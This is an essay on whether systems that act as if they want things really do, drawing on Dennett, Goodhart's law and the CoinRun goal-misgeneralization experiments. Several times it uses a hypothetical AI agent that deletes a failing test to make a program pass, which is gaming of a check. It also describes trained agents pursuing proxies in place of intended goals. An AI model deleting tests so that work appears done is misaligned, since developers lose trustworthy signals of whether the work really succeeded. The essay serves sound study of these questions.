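# Does a system that acts as if it wants something really want it?

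## What it means to act as if one wants something

A system acts as if it wants a result when it behaves in ways that tend to bring the result about, whatever causes the behaviour. Whether it also wants the result is a separate question, and people who agree on every detail of the behaviour still disagree about it. People explain most of what others do by what they want. For example, a neighbour walks to the shop because she wants milk. People readily explain the behaviour of animals in the same way, and increasingly that of machines. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued for over fifty years about which things such explanations apply to, and about what makes the explanations true when they are true.

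A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the boiler on when the air cools below that point and off again when the air is warm enough. If someone leaves a window open, the boiler runs for longer. The room stays near 20 degrees through many disturbances, much as it would if the thermostat wanted it to. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) wrote that even thermostats "can be said to have beliefs". The philosopher John Searle thought this absurd. In a passage that Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints, Searle recalls asking McCarthy what his thermostat believed. McCarthy replied that it had three beliefs: too hot, too cold and just right. A blog summary of McCarthy's paper, *7 John McCarthy Papers in 7 Weeks* (2012), adds that the thermostat has one goal, that the room should be OK.

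The two sides agree on how the devices work but disagree on how simple a device can be and still count as wanting something. Daniel Dennett is willing to describe thermostats in terms of beliefs and wants. Jonathan Bennett's reply, *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, suggests one place to draw the line. An animal looks for food in many different ways, in response to many different sensory inputs, and no single physiological explanation covers just those behaviours. Saying that the animal wants food identifies what they have in common. A thermostat hardly needs such a description, since one short mechanical explanation covers all its behaviour.

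A person's behavior can be as hard to interpret as a device's. Suppose a woman says she wants to eat less but takes a second helping at dinner. Her statement and her conduct are evidence of different wants. To say what she really wants, an observer must decide which evidence counts for more or accept that she has both wants and they conflict.

Suppose a developer tells an AI agent, here a language model with tools for running commands and editing files, to make a program pass its tests. The agent works for two hours, tries again after each error, keeps a note that the job is unfinished, and finally deletes the one test that still fails. One observer might say that it wanted to finish the task. Another might say that it wanted the tests to pass and didn't care about the program, or that it wanted whatever its training had rewarded. A sceptic would say that it wanted nothing and that training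 had made this sequence of actions likely.

Behaviour alone does not easily show whether a system wants something. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) compares language models with a dog that has noticed some unattended food. An observer who is confident about the dog's drives can infer its beliefs from its actions. With a language model, the observer is often unsure of both the drives (if there are any) and the beliefs, so many combinations of the two fit the same action.

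Two papers from September 2026 show that the question remains unsettled. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* accepts that "as-if" descriptions of AI systems can be useful, but warns against mistaking sophisticated behaviour for evidence of intentionality (the way a mental state is about something). *Can AI systems have free will?* finds good reasons to regard many AI systems as agents with beliefs and desires, though this conclusion depends a good deal on how it defines belief and desire.

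### The terms

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to have a tendency to act so as to bring it about. A person can have this tendency without acting on it. Janet may crave a mango but stay at home because she is not willing to go shopping, yet she would get one if it were less trouble. This simple version of the theory counts too many tendencies as desires, since a woman who stutters has a tendency to stutter but no desire to do so. Many defenders therefore say that a person who desires something has a tendency to do whatever she believes is likely to bring it about. On this version, a device such as a thermostat needs beliefs before it can have desires.

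*Can AI systems have free will?* defines a desire differently, as a representation of a target state to be achieved, or a ranking of such states. This definition requires the system to have a representation, whereas the dispositional theory requires only tendencies. The AI agent looks like a strong candidate because its task is written in its notes. Whether the thermostat's dial qualifies depends on what counts as a representation.

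An *intrinsic desire* is a desire for something for its own sake, and an *instrumental desire* is a desire for something as a means to something else. A person who wants a bus ticket, for example, normally wants it only to travel. A desire can also be both. The Stanford entry gives the example of a father who wants his child to do well, partly for the child's sake and partly because he would lose sleep otherwise.

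A *second-order desire* is a desire to have, or to be moved by, some other desire. Someone kept awake by a drunk in the street wants to yell at him, and also wants not to act on that urge. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt held that the capacity for such desires distinguishes persons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that these desires are often mundane, since the person kept awake may want to hold back only because he does not want rocks thrown at his window.

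An *explicit goal* is one that a system can state, or can store as a goal and consult when it plans. A shopping list that the shopper consults is an everyday example. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) emphasizes that language agents store ordinary English sentences in memory, and that the presence of a given sentence there directly affects what the agent does. A goal can be explicit without having much effect, as when someone writes a New Year's resolution and soon forgets it.

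Machine learning supplies two more terms. A *policy* is the rule, learned or built in, that determines what a system does in each situation. A driver who brakes at every red light without thinking is following a policy, and the thermostat's entire policy can be written in two lines. A *reward* is the signal a trainer uses to make some behaviour more likely, such as the biscuit a dog gets for sitting. The trained system does not necessarily pursue the reward. The dog may sit to get biscuits, but it may also keep sitting on command for years after the biscuits stop.

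A *proxy* is something that correlates with a goal in familiar conditions, and that people or machines pursue or measure instead of the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts its players on height alone. Height correlates with ability up to a point, and measuring it is much easier than holding a season of trials.

### Goodhart's law

A well-known weakness of proxies gets its name from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks hoping to control inflation began to set targets for the quantity of money, which they thought they might be able to manage. Each country tended to choose the measure of money that had so far kept the steadiest relationship with incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen as targets.

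The economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, remarked on this at a conference in Sydney in July 1975, saying that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the proceedings, identifies his paper "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience" as the first to refer to Goodhart's law. In a first-person account that a blog on central banking reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on only limited observation.

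The wording most people now know is broader: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, whose 1997 article *'Improving ratings'* dealt with the audit of British universities. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) illustrates it with colonial Hanoi, where the authorities paid a bounty for rat tails, assuming that each tail meant a dead rat. Rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed and supply more tails.

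Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue what people intend, have their own version. *Goodhart's Law*, a reference page on LessWrong, a forum where many of them write, describes a proxy that stops being a good proxy once it becomes the target of "optimization pressure", meaning an intensive search for whatever scores highest on it.

None of these wordings of Goodhart's law is a theorem, and the law does not hold to the same degree everywhere. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on how the gap between the measure and the goal is distributed, and in particular on the distribution's tail, meaning how often very large gaps occur. The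 law is more likely to hold when the tail is long.

A reward in training is usually a proxy for what the trainer hopes to get. Similarly, an observer who concludes that a system wants something has found a regularity in how it behaved under the conditions it happened to face.

### Prediction, cause and welfare

People arguing about what a system wants often confuse three questions that have different answers: which description of the system predicts its behavior, what inside the system causes that behavior, and whether anything is good or bad for the system.

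Prediction is the least demanding of these, and for many purposes it is all that anyone needs. McCarthy thought it useful to ascribe wants to a machine when doing so helps people understand its structure, predict its behaviour, or repair it. Ascribing wants is most straightforward for machines whose structure people know, such as thermostats, but he thought it most useful for things whose structure they know very incompletely. Even an engineer with the full program listing may be unable to observe the program's current state, and a complete simulation might run a billion times too slowly to help. A description in terms of beliefs and goals can then be more practical. People need predictions to decide how far to rely on a system or a person, as when a company decides whether to leave an AI agent alone with a live database overnight, or a host decides how much to cook for a guest who says she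 is dieting. The host can predict quite well from what the guest ate at past dinners, without knowing how appetite works.

Finding the cause of a system's behaviour requires looking inside the system, or at least making inferences about what is there. McCarthy's paper contrasts behavioural definitions of a mental quality, which refer to what a system does or would do, with structural ones, which refer to its state. Two agents may delete the same failing test for different reasons. One may have consulted a stored instruction to make every test pass, while training may have left the other with a general habit of removing whatever blocks it. The developer can fix the first by rewriting the instruction, but she may have to retrain the second, and she should expect its habit to appear in other work. The cause also affects how far to trust a system in untested conditions. Similarly, an evaluator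 who wants to call a model's false statement deceptive has to know something about what the model believed and what it was trying to achieve.

A system's welfare is a separate question from what it will do and why. An engineer could predict a thermostat perfectly and trace every cause in it without learning whether a cold room is bad for it. Most people would say that nothing is bad for a thermostat. The dieter clearly does have a welfare, and a friend who takes the serving dish away has to consider whether this is kind. Whether AI agents have a welfare is an open question. Some philosophers hold that a life goes better to the extent that its owner's desires are satisfied, and on that view what an agent wants bears directly on what would harm it. *AI Wellbeing* concludes that a wide range of accounts of belief and desire allow language agents to have both, though it grants that some who model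 these states closely on human psychology may disagree. Others would ask first whether the agent can feel anything. Whether an agent has a welfare affects how people ought to treat it, including whether switching it off in the middle of a task could wrong it and whether its makers owe it anything.

### Four positions

Four positions on wanting recur in the literature.

- The *intentional stance* is Dennett's strategy of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and according to Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in abundance really does have them.
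- *Goodhart-style accounts* hold that an attributed want is good only over a range of conditions, and that strong optimisation outside the range shows where the attribution fails.
- The *internal view* requires an internal goal, a state inside the system that represents an outcome and that the system uses to choose actions leading to it.
- A last group of theories holds that desire is more than a tendency to act, and finds its essence, or a missing part of it, in pleasure, in the appearance of goodness, in attention, or in learning from reward.

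## The intentional stance: to want is to be reliably predicted as wanting

Dennett holds that if the best way to predict a system is to treat it as wanting something, there is no further question about whether it really does. He writes mostly about belief, but he treats desire the same way.

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, claimed only that ascribing beliefs and desires to some systems is a useful way to explain and predict them. He thought the worry about whether a chess computer really had beliefs and desires was misplaced, because an opponent who spoke of its "information" and "goals" instead would make the same predictions. Ten years later, in *True Believers*, he went further and made a claim about what wanting is.

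### Three ways to predict a chess program

Someone playing against a chess computer can try to predict its next move in three ways. If she takes the *physical stance*, she uses the machine's material state and the laws of nature, tracing the current from the keyboard through every circuit to the reply. This would work in principle, but nobody could do the calculation. People mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, such as predicting that a machine won't respond because it isn't plugged in.

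From the *design stance*, she ignores the machine's materials and assumes it will do what its designers built it to do. If she has the program, she can work out the move by following its instructions step by step, provided nothing breaks. People take the same stance towards an alarm clock when they predict it will ring at seven without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Dennett thought the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way.

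From the *intentional stance*, she also assumes that the program is well designed, and asks which move would be most rational. The answer depends on the goals and rules of chess and on the information she takes the program to have. That information may include facts about her, for example that she cannot see four moves ahead. Often she cannot find a single best move, but of the many legal moves in a typical position, perhaps half a dozen have any merit. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, estimates that the intentional stance can usually rule out ninety percent of the legal moves.

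Someone predicting the machine's behavior can change stance to suit her purpose. An opponent does best with the intentional stance, a programmer improving the machine needs the design stance, and a repairer needs the physical stance. Prediction takes less work but becomes riskier with each step away from the physical stance. A design-stance prediction fails if a part breaks, and an intentional-stance prediction also fails if the program has a weakness its designers overlooked.

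### Working out what a system ought to want

An observer who takes the intentional stance treats the system as rational, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, and predicts that it will act to satisfy those desires given those beliefs. Dennett gives the example of a mouse that can see a cat on its left and some cheese on its right. So it ought to believe that both are there, and it ought to want to eat and to stay out of danger. Anyone can therefore predict that it will go right, without knowing anything about maze experiments or how this mouse was brought up.

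Dennett's rule for beliefs is to ascribe to a system every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. A person in a crowded room could easily learn the ratio of people wearing glasses to people wearing trousers, but she usually has no interest in it and so forms no belief about it. False beliefs need a special explanation, such as a lie from someone she had good reason to trust. For desires, the observer starts with those that need no justification, including survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and adds whatever the system believes is good for it or is a means to something else it wants. Bizarre or harmful desires also need a special explanation. The observer first assumes that the system is perfectly rational, then lowers that estimate as the system makes mistakes.

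Speech lets an observer ascribe much more specific wants. Nobody could tell from a silent diner's behaviour that he wants a two-egg mushroom omelette and half a bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy. But Dennett thinks that speech also makes wants look more exact than they were. People often cannot say what they want without being more specific than they had in mind, and once they have said it, they have a stake in getting exactly that.

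Appealing to what a system *ought* to want also deals with a circularity that troubled behaviourists. Suppose a man is standing under a tree. This is evidence that he believes it is raining, but only if he wants to stay dry. It is also evidence that he wants to stay dry, but only if he believes the tree will shelter him. Asking him helps only if he wants to tell the truth. Dennett breaks the circle by assuming that evolution has generally given people the beliefs and desires that suit their circumstances.

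This assumption is much less secure for AI systems. In *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a post on a forum for alignment researchers, jbkjr (2021) asks how an observer could begin to ascribe desires to an AI without being able to assume that it wants survival, food or comfort. A developer whose agent deletes a failing test can use the agent's behaviour and her knowledge of its training, but she has no list of basic needs to start from.

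### Patterns that an observer can miss

If the intentional stance is only a shortcut for limited minds, wants might be a convenient fiction. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised this possibility with Dennett through a story about Martians who can predict every human movement from the motions of particles, much as an engineer predicts a thermostat, without needing to ascribe desires to anyone. People would then seem to have desires only from the point of view of observers as limited as themselves.

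Dennett replies that these Martians would miss something objective. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, they can predict exactly how his fingers will move and his vocal cords vibrate. But they fail to see that countless other movements, by this broker or another, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. The description "he wants to buy 500 shares" covers all of these movements. Dennett also imagines a woman who answers the telephone, learns that the caller is coming home within the hour with his boss, and asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. A human listener predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. A Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating every turn and near-collision along the route.

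A human observer who refused to ascribe wants would predict much worse, but the Martians would not, since they get every event right. A critic could add that the Martians might also work out, one case at a time, what would have happened if the broker had moved differently. They would still need an enormous list of cases, while the human listener needs only one sentence. *Real Patterns* makes this difference in length the test of whether a pattern is real.

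Dennett describes a picture of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety, with each row alternating between ten black dots and ten white ones, starting with black. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, far more than sending the rule. If the printer got some dots wrong, the sender can send the rule and a list of the exceptions. Data contain a pattern if some description of them is shorter than the dot-by-dot one, whether or not anyone has thought of it.

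A pattern can contain many errors and still shorten the description. If each dot has a probability p of being wrong, the best possible code needs on average about 900 × H(p) bits to specify the errors, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). That is about 73 bits with 1 percent of the dots wrong and about 730 with 25 percent, so a description that uses the rule is still shorter than the full 900 bits. With half the dots wrong, there is no saving and therefore no pattern. By this standard, a person can really want something even though she quite often acts against it, as long as ascribing the want to her still shortens the description of what she does.

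Dennett also argues that someone who bets on a real pattern, and chooses odds that allow for its usual rate of error, will do better than chance. He remarks that no one has ever got rich by betting on the patterns that astrologers see, though some have by selling them.

His most elaborate example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells devised by the mathematician John Conway. Each cell is either on or off. At each tick, a cell with exactly two of its eight neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three on will be on, and every other cell will be off. Anyone who knows this rule can predict the whole future of the grid with certainty. In principle, one could also build a general-purpose computer out of these cells and program it to play chess. By one estimate, a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would take about ten trillion cells and need a screen three kilometres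 across. From far enough back to see the whole screen, it would look like a hazy glow. But an observer who guessed that the glow was playing chess could predict it by looking for White's best move, instead of calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. So there can be a real pattern of goal-seeking even in a world whose physics an observer knows completely.

On Dennett's view, a system can want something without having a matching structure inside it. He distinguishes the pattern in what people do from a second pattern, in their brains, that might produce it. He thinks the first is beyond reasonable doubt, while the evidence for the second is suggestive at best. He still holds that beliefs and desires have effects, though some readers took him to deny it. His example is a restaurant sign that says "Free Lunch". The sign will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in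 Tokyo, and the beliefs it produces in passers-by explain the difference far better than the colour of the lettering does. He thinks that to find a predictive pattern of this kind is to find a cause.

According to Dennett, two conflicting interpretations of a person may describe equally real patterns, and there may be no deeper fact about which one gives her true beliefs and desires. Many people find this hard to accept. Suppose Brown and Jones interpret the same woman, Ella, differently. Both predict her well, and when they disagree, neither is consistently right. Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself, Jones predicts that she won't, and Brown is right. Jones can count this as one of the errors he had allowed for, as Brown did when he was wrong about what she would order for dinner. There may likewise be no deeper fact about what the dieter who takes a second helping really wants. Dennett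 also allows that when people seem to deceive or contradict themselves, the intentional stance may give no clear answer about what they believe or want, because no clear answer exists.

### Thermostats and people

Dennett is willing to grant a thermostat about half a dozen beliefs and fewer desires, but immediately adds that this is too generous. The thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. An engineer could connect the same mechanism to other parts to regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Its "desire" is about a warm room only because someone has connected it to a thermometer and a boiler. Its own workings support, at most, a tendency to keep some quantity within limits.

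The engineer could also make the device more elaborate. She might give it an eye to spot shivering people, an ear so that they can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to infer that it is probably somewhere cold if told that it is in Winnipeg in December. She might let it choose its own fuel, buy from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs that the device could do. Once nobody can think of another setting in which it would work, Dennett is willing to say that it has beliefs about heat and about this particular room. He borrows a comparison from McCarthy, who pointed out that the longer an enciphered message is, the less likely it is to have two unrelated readings that both make sense.

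People are much further along the same scale. Dennett sees no "magic moment" at which a device acquires a real representation of the world, and so no point at which wanting begins. But he thinks the scale is long, and that knowing how a thermostat works gives an engineer very little idea of how a person works. He also reverses the order of explanation of an internal view. An observer first finds that the intentional stance works, and then interprets some of the system's internal states as representations because of their role in regulating its behaviour.

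### The lectern that wants to stay where it is

If successful prediction is enough for wanting, everything may count as wanting something. Dennett raises this problem himself, using the lectern he was speaking from. One could say that the lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does.

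Dennett replies that ascribing a belief and a desire to the lectern predicts nothing the audience did not already know. They knew the lectern would stay still and chose the belief and desire to fit. With people, animals and some computers, the intentional stance lets observers make predictions they could not make in any other practical way.

Dennett holds that anyone is free to take up the intentional stance or not, but how well it would work is an objective fact. This is his answer to the worry that wanting depends on how clever the observer is, since a good enough engineer could do without the stance in many more cases. He agrees that it would be intolerable if something had beliefs for one observer and lacked them for a cleverer one. The compression test makes his answer easier to defend, because "It stays where it is" is already about as short as a description can get, and adding a belief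 and a desire makes it longer. Later researchers have built formal measures of goal-directedness on much the same comparison.

That seems enough to exclude the lectern. It also weakens the case for the thermostat because, as Bennett pointed out, one short mechanical explanation already covers its behaviour. Dennett's list of things for which the strategy works includes clams, apple trees that are cautious about blossoming, and even lightning, which an electrician once told him always "wants" to find the best path to ground. He concedes that some of these are metaphors or worse, but declines to draw a line between them and the genuine cases, because the strategy works on all of them at least a little. A reader who accepts the reply about the lectern has good reason to say that the thermostat barely wants anything, and that lightning wants even less. The account can accommodate that if it allows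 wanting to come in degrees.

### A machine that looks up its answers

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds a typed conversation by looking up what to say. Its programmers have written out and stored every sensible conversation that a person could type in an hour. Each time someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and sends back the next line. It would converse as well as a person does. Block concluded that it would have the intelligence of a toaster, because the only intelligence it displayed belonged to its programmers.

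Block used the example against behavioural definitions of intelligence, but it also works against behavioural accounts of wanting. Suppose the machine argues for an hour that it should be allowed a holiday by the sea. Anyone talking to it would predict its replies well by assuming that it wants the holiday. But most people who learned how it worked would say that it wants nothing.

*True Believers* can be used to reply to Block, though Dennett did not write it with him in mind. Dennett observes that making a system ten percent more capable, with more inputs or more words to recognise, tends to increase its internal complexity by orders of magnitude. A stored table is the extreme case. If a person could make any of 1,000 sensible remarks at each of twenty turns, the conversation could go in 10⁶⁰ different ways, and the machine would need an entry for each. The Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰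 atoms. A brain produces suitable behaviour with a few pounds of cells, so it must use principles that generate the behaviour as needed. Dennett therefore claims that his test, although based only on behaviour, severely constrains what can be inside anything that passes it.

Block knew that nobody could build his machine, but he held that a definition of intelligence has to give the right answer about possible machines as well as actual ones. If Dennett's account is meant to define wanting in every conceivable case, either the example counts against it or Dennett has to accept that the machine does want the holiday. The example is a much weaker objection if the account is about which actual things want something, because any actual system that responds sensibly across a very wide range of situations must do something other than look up answers.

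Computers can play any chess ending with seven pieces or fewer perfectly by looking up each move in a complete table. Their opponents still predict the moves by asking what would win, so the intentional stance works, within this very narrow range, on a system that does no planning during the game. Predictive success over a narrow range is therefore poor evidence of how a system chooses its actions. To rule out a table, an observer has to test the system in many situations that nobody could have prepared for.

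### Ascribing desires to oneself

jbkjr argues that a person's sense of wanting things comes from some parts of the mind modelling the rest as an agent, in the same way that they model other people. A desire that someone notices in herself is still external to whatever part of her mind notices it. jbkjr therefore rejects the common feeling that our own desires, which we feel, differ in kind from those of a thermostat or a program, which we only infer. If jbkjr is right, much of the puzzlement about whether a system "really" is an agent comes from treating one's own case as special. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who summarised the post for a newsletter, argued that it makes sense for a system to model itself approximately, in terms of goals and beliefs, because it usually can't model itself in full detail.

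Commenters on jbkjr's post disagreed widely about what follows from it. Alex Flint, in a later review, called the claim about self-ascription the most important part, and concluded that it is neither true that people really are agents nor true that they really are not. Gordon Seidoh Worley went further and said that there is no observer-independent fact about whether anything "is" anything. Chris Leong thought that being well predicted by the intentional stance is only one part of what people mean by agency. Another part concerns a thing's inner workings, in particular whether it has goals, can model what would happen if it acted differently, and uses such models to pursue its goals. His example was a metal ball that seems to move purposefully because a magnet controls it. The ball on its own is not an agent when judged by its inner workings.

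A defender of Dennett can deal with the ball fairly easily, since it would stop behaving purposefully as soon as someone took the magnet away, and the best way to predict its movements would be to attribute the purpose to whoever was moving the magnet. Leong's wider point is harder to dismiss. Even if people find out about their own desires by inference, that may tell us little about what wanting is. A doctor with a fever detects it with the same thermometer she uses on her patients, but the fever doesn't consist in her reading it.

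The post also goes beyond Dennett when it claims that a system effectively stops looking like an agent once someone perfectly understands its mechanism. Dennett used his story of the Martians to argue almost the reverse, that the pattern of beliefs and desires would still be there even if someone understood the mechanism completely.

### Predicting behaviour in new conditions

Shah generally agreed with the post but thought that it understated a problem. People who argue that advanced AI could be dangerous say that a system, once deployed, will do something new that leads to human extinction. When asked why it would do that, they usually answer that it will be pursuing the wrong goal. If "pursuing a goal" only means that the intentional stance predicts the system's behaviour well, this answer explains nothing, and leaves open why the stance should keep predicting well. The stance has worked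 in the situations observed so far, none of which involved human extinction. Shah concluded that the argument needs other support, such as details of how the systems work inside, trends in measured behaviour, or an analysis of what kinds of solution their training tends to favour.

jbkjr replied that an observer can demand more of an intentional description than a good fit to past behaviour, and can require it to hold in new conditions as well. To build a description that does, the observer would want it to mirror the actual causes of the behaviour as closely as possible, which takes further assumptions about the system's architecture and training. Those assumptions add to the intentional stance without replacing it as an account of what "agent" means. Shah agreed with all of this.

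Their agreement is consistent with Dennett's account of the concept, but they concede that the concept alone cannot support a forecast. Dennett had made a similar point fifty years earlier in *Intentional Systems*, where he calls intentional theory "vacuous as psychology" because it presupposes that a system is rational and does not explain how it manages to be. He compares each use of the stance to a loan, which a theorist must eventually repay by finding a mechanism that produces the assumed rationality. The objection also applies to anyone who uses "want" in a purely behavioural sense when arguing about AI, as Nate Soares does when discussing systems that succeed at long tasks.

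The intentional stance can help us predict behavior in new conditions. Dennett imagines a mouse that has learned to take exactly four steps forward and press a bar with its nose for food. An experimenter then moves the bar an inch further away. If we describe the mouse's training as a sequence of bodily movements, we should expect it to take four steps and jab its nose into empty air. If we take the intentional stance, we expect a fifth step, because the mouse wants the food. Nearly everyone would bet on the fifth step, and they would have evidence beyond the mouse's record in that box, because natural selection has shaped mice to find food when the details change.

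The developer whose agent deletes failing tests has no comparable assurance. Even after seeing it delete them in fifty projects, she would not know whether it wants the tests to pass or has a general habit of removing obstacles, so she could not predict what it will do when a monitoring program keeps interrupting it.

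## Goodhart-style accounts: attributed wants hold only within a range

On Goodhart-style accounts, the developer's difficulty with her test-deleting agent is general. Someone who says that a system wants X is claiming only that this description holds over some range of conditions, and the claim is incomplete until they say roughly what that range is.

Two different arguments go by this name. Most writers apply Goodhart's law to systems that training or incentives have shaped to pursue a proxy. Such a system acts as if it wants X only while pursuing the proxy also brings about X. Charlie Steiner, in *Reducing Goodhart*, a series of forum posts begun in 2021, applies the law to the observer's descriptions instead. Two descriptions of what a person wants may agree in everyday life but disagree once something makes the world very different. Writers who make the first argument usually assume there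 is a right answer about what the system wanted all along, while Steiner thinks there may be none.

### The coin and the wall

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin without touching enemies or obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a neural network to play it on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps. The network got a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers then moved the coin to random reachable places and had the network play without further training. It still dodged the enemies skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right end of the level.

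Anyone who had watched the training would have said that the agent wanted the coin, and would have predicted its behavior well. "It wants to reach the wall" and "it wants to go right" would have predicted its behavior equally well, since all three descriptions agree whenever the coin is beside the wall at the right-hand end. Moving the coin ruled out the first description. To separate the other two, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and went through and kept going right every time.

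Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*. The agent keeps its skills in new conditions but appears to pursue something other than its training reward. Their definition compares two hypotheses about a path τ that the system takes. On one, the system is an agent pursuing some reward R. On the other, it is a device following a fixed rule d that links what it observes to what it does. Each hypothesis gets a probability by averaging over the possible rewards or rules:

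p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), and p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d),

where η is the weight that the observer gives each reward or rule beforehand. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the system earns little reward in the new conditions, yet the agent hypothesis makes its path more probable than the device hypothesis does.

They checked the definition on paths through a 20 by 20 grid, which they generated by simple rules instead of training a network. The method gave paths that led straight to the goal's old location a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent. It gave about 0.07 to paths that wandered at random until they met one memorised route and then followed it. So outside the range where an attributed want holds, a different want may predict the system better, as "go right" did in CoinRun, or there may be no want that predicts it.

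Langosco and colleagues expect that when a network learns a proxy, such as going right instead of getting the coin that earns the reward, the proxy is easier to learn than the real objective. It may depend on simpler features, or the network may encounter it more often. They tested the second possibility in a maze of keys and chests, where the agent earned reward only for opening chests and used up a key on each. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. When they reversed the proportions, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless. They compare this to humans, whom evolution selected for leaving descendants but who mostly care more about food and love.

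In another of their mazes, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89 percent of the time. It is harder to say whether this was a mistake, because that depends on whether the trainers meant the agent to collect lines or yellow things, and the training was consistent with both.

These experiments differ from the story of the rat tails in Hanoi. The authorities there paid for the wrong thing, whereas the CoinRun reward was exactly what the researchers intended. At test time, the researchers only moved the coin; they didn't optimize the proxy any harder. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, warn that people use the law's name for several distinct failures. In both CoinRun and Hanoi, a correlation held while the system was learning and broke afterwards.

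Later work confirmed the result and showed how to change it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level went on to reach coins placed anywhere. Langosco and colleagues had already found a large improvement when only 2 percent of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent that kept learning in levels with displaced coins, but received no information about reward there, went for the coin. The same paper attributes its ordinary agent's small advantage over a baseline, 3.63 percent, to better avoidance of monsters, lava and dead ends, and expresses doubt that the agent had any interest in the coin.

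All of these agents are small by current standards. Each of the original networks took about 30 hours to train on a single graphics processor. The experiments show that a system can act for a long time as if it wants one thing and then turn out to pursue another, but they don't measure how often this happens in larger systems with more varied training.

### When people adopt the measure

People can also come to pursue a proxy, often willingly. Nguyen's *Value Capture* (2024) describes a European holiday that a relative of his took with two old friends, John and Shelley, who wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. John and Shelley wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't met their daily target. Nguyen guesses that they never decided steps mattered more than art or friendship, but the step count was clearer than anything that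 might have competed with it.

In *value capture*, a person or group adopts a value from outside, usually a simplified or numerical one, and lets it dominate their decisions without adapting it to their own circumstances. Nguyen's main example comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied how American students choose law schools. Before *US News and World Report* began ranking law schools, students had to compare schools with different missions, such as corporate work, research or social activism, which made them think about why they wanted to study law. After the rankings appeared, most students seemed to want to get into the "best" school, meaning the highest-ranked one. Some were only responding to incentives, because employers also care about rankings. An observer who saw only the application forms could hardly have distinguished these students from those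 who cared about the ranking itself.

Nguyen does not object to proxies as such. A woman who wants to be healthy, in a sense she finds hard to put into words, may aim for a number of steps for a few months and then ask whether she feels better. If not, she drops or changes the target. This is not value capture, because she still judges the target by her fuller idea of health. In what Nguyen calls *application capture*, a person keeps her old description of her values but uses the measure to decide whether she is living up to them. For example, an academic says she cares about truth and understanding, but she judges each of her papers by its citations and writes more papers like the highly cited ones.

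On an ordinary day, a walker who counts steps to stay healthy behaves just like one who has come to want a high count for its own sake. They behave differently once more steps no longer serve their health. If walking begins to hurt their knees, for instance, only the first stops. Like moving the coin, this test shows that the two walkers wanted different things even while their behaviour was identical. The academic is a harder case. If a colleague showed her that her most cited paper had taught nobody anything, she might well be embarrassed, and that would be some evidence that she still wants understanding as well as citations.

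John and Shelley presumably did once look forward to dinner with their friends, whereas the CoinRun agent, as far as anyone can tell, never wanted the coin. Goodhart's law is usually described as a measure drifting away from a fixed goal, but in value capture the person may lose the goal and keep the measure.

Nguyen objects that values work best when people fit them to their own lives. When he took up rock climbing, he tried to advance up the standard scale of difficulty, and it made him miserable. He then began looking for elegant climbs and doing them with as much control as he could, and he came home restored. He could tell from his boredom and dread that the first goal was a bad fit. A standardised measure has to stay the same for everyone, so a person who adopts it unchanged gives up this kind of adjustment. Nguyen thinks this is sometimes worthwhile, since ready-made values are clear,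 motivating and easy to justify to others.

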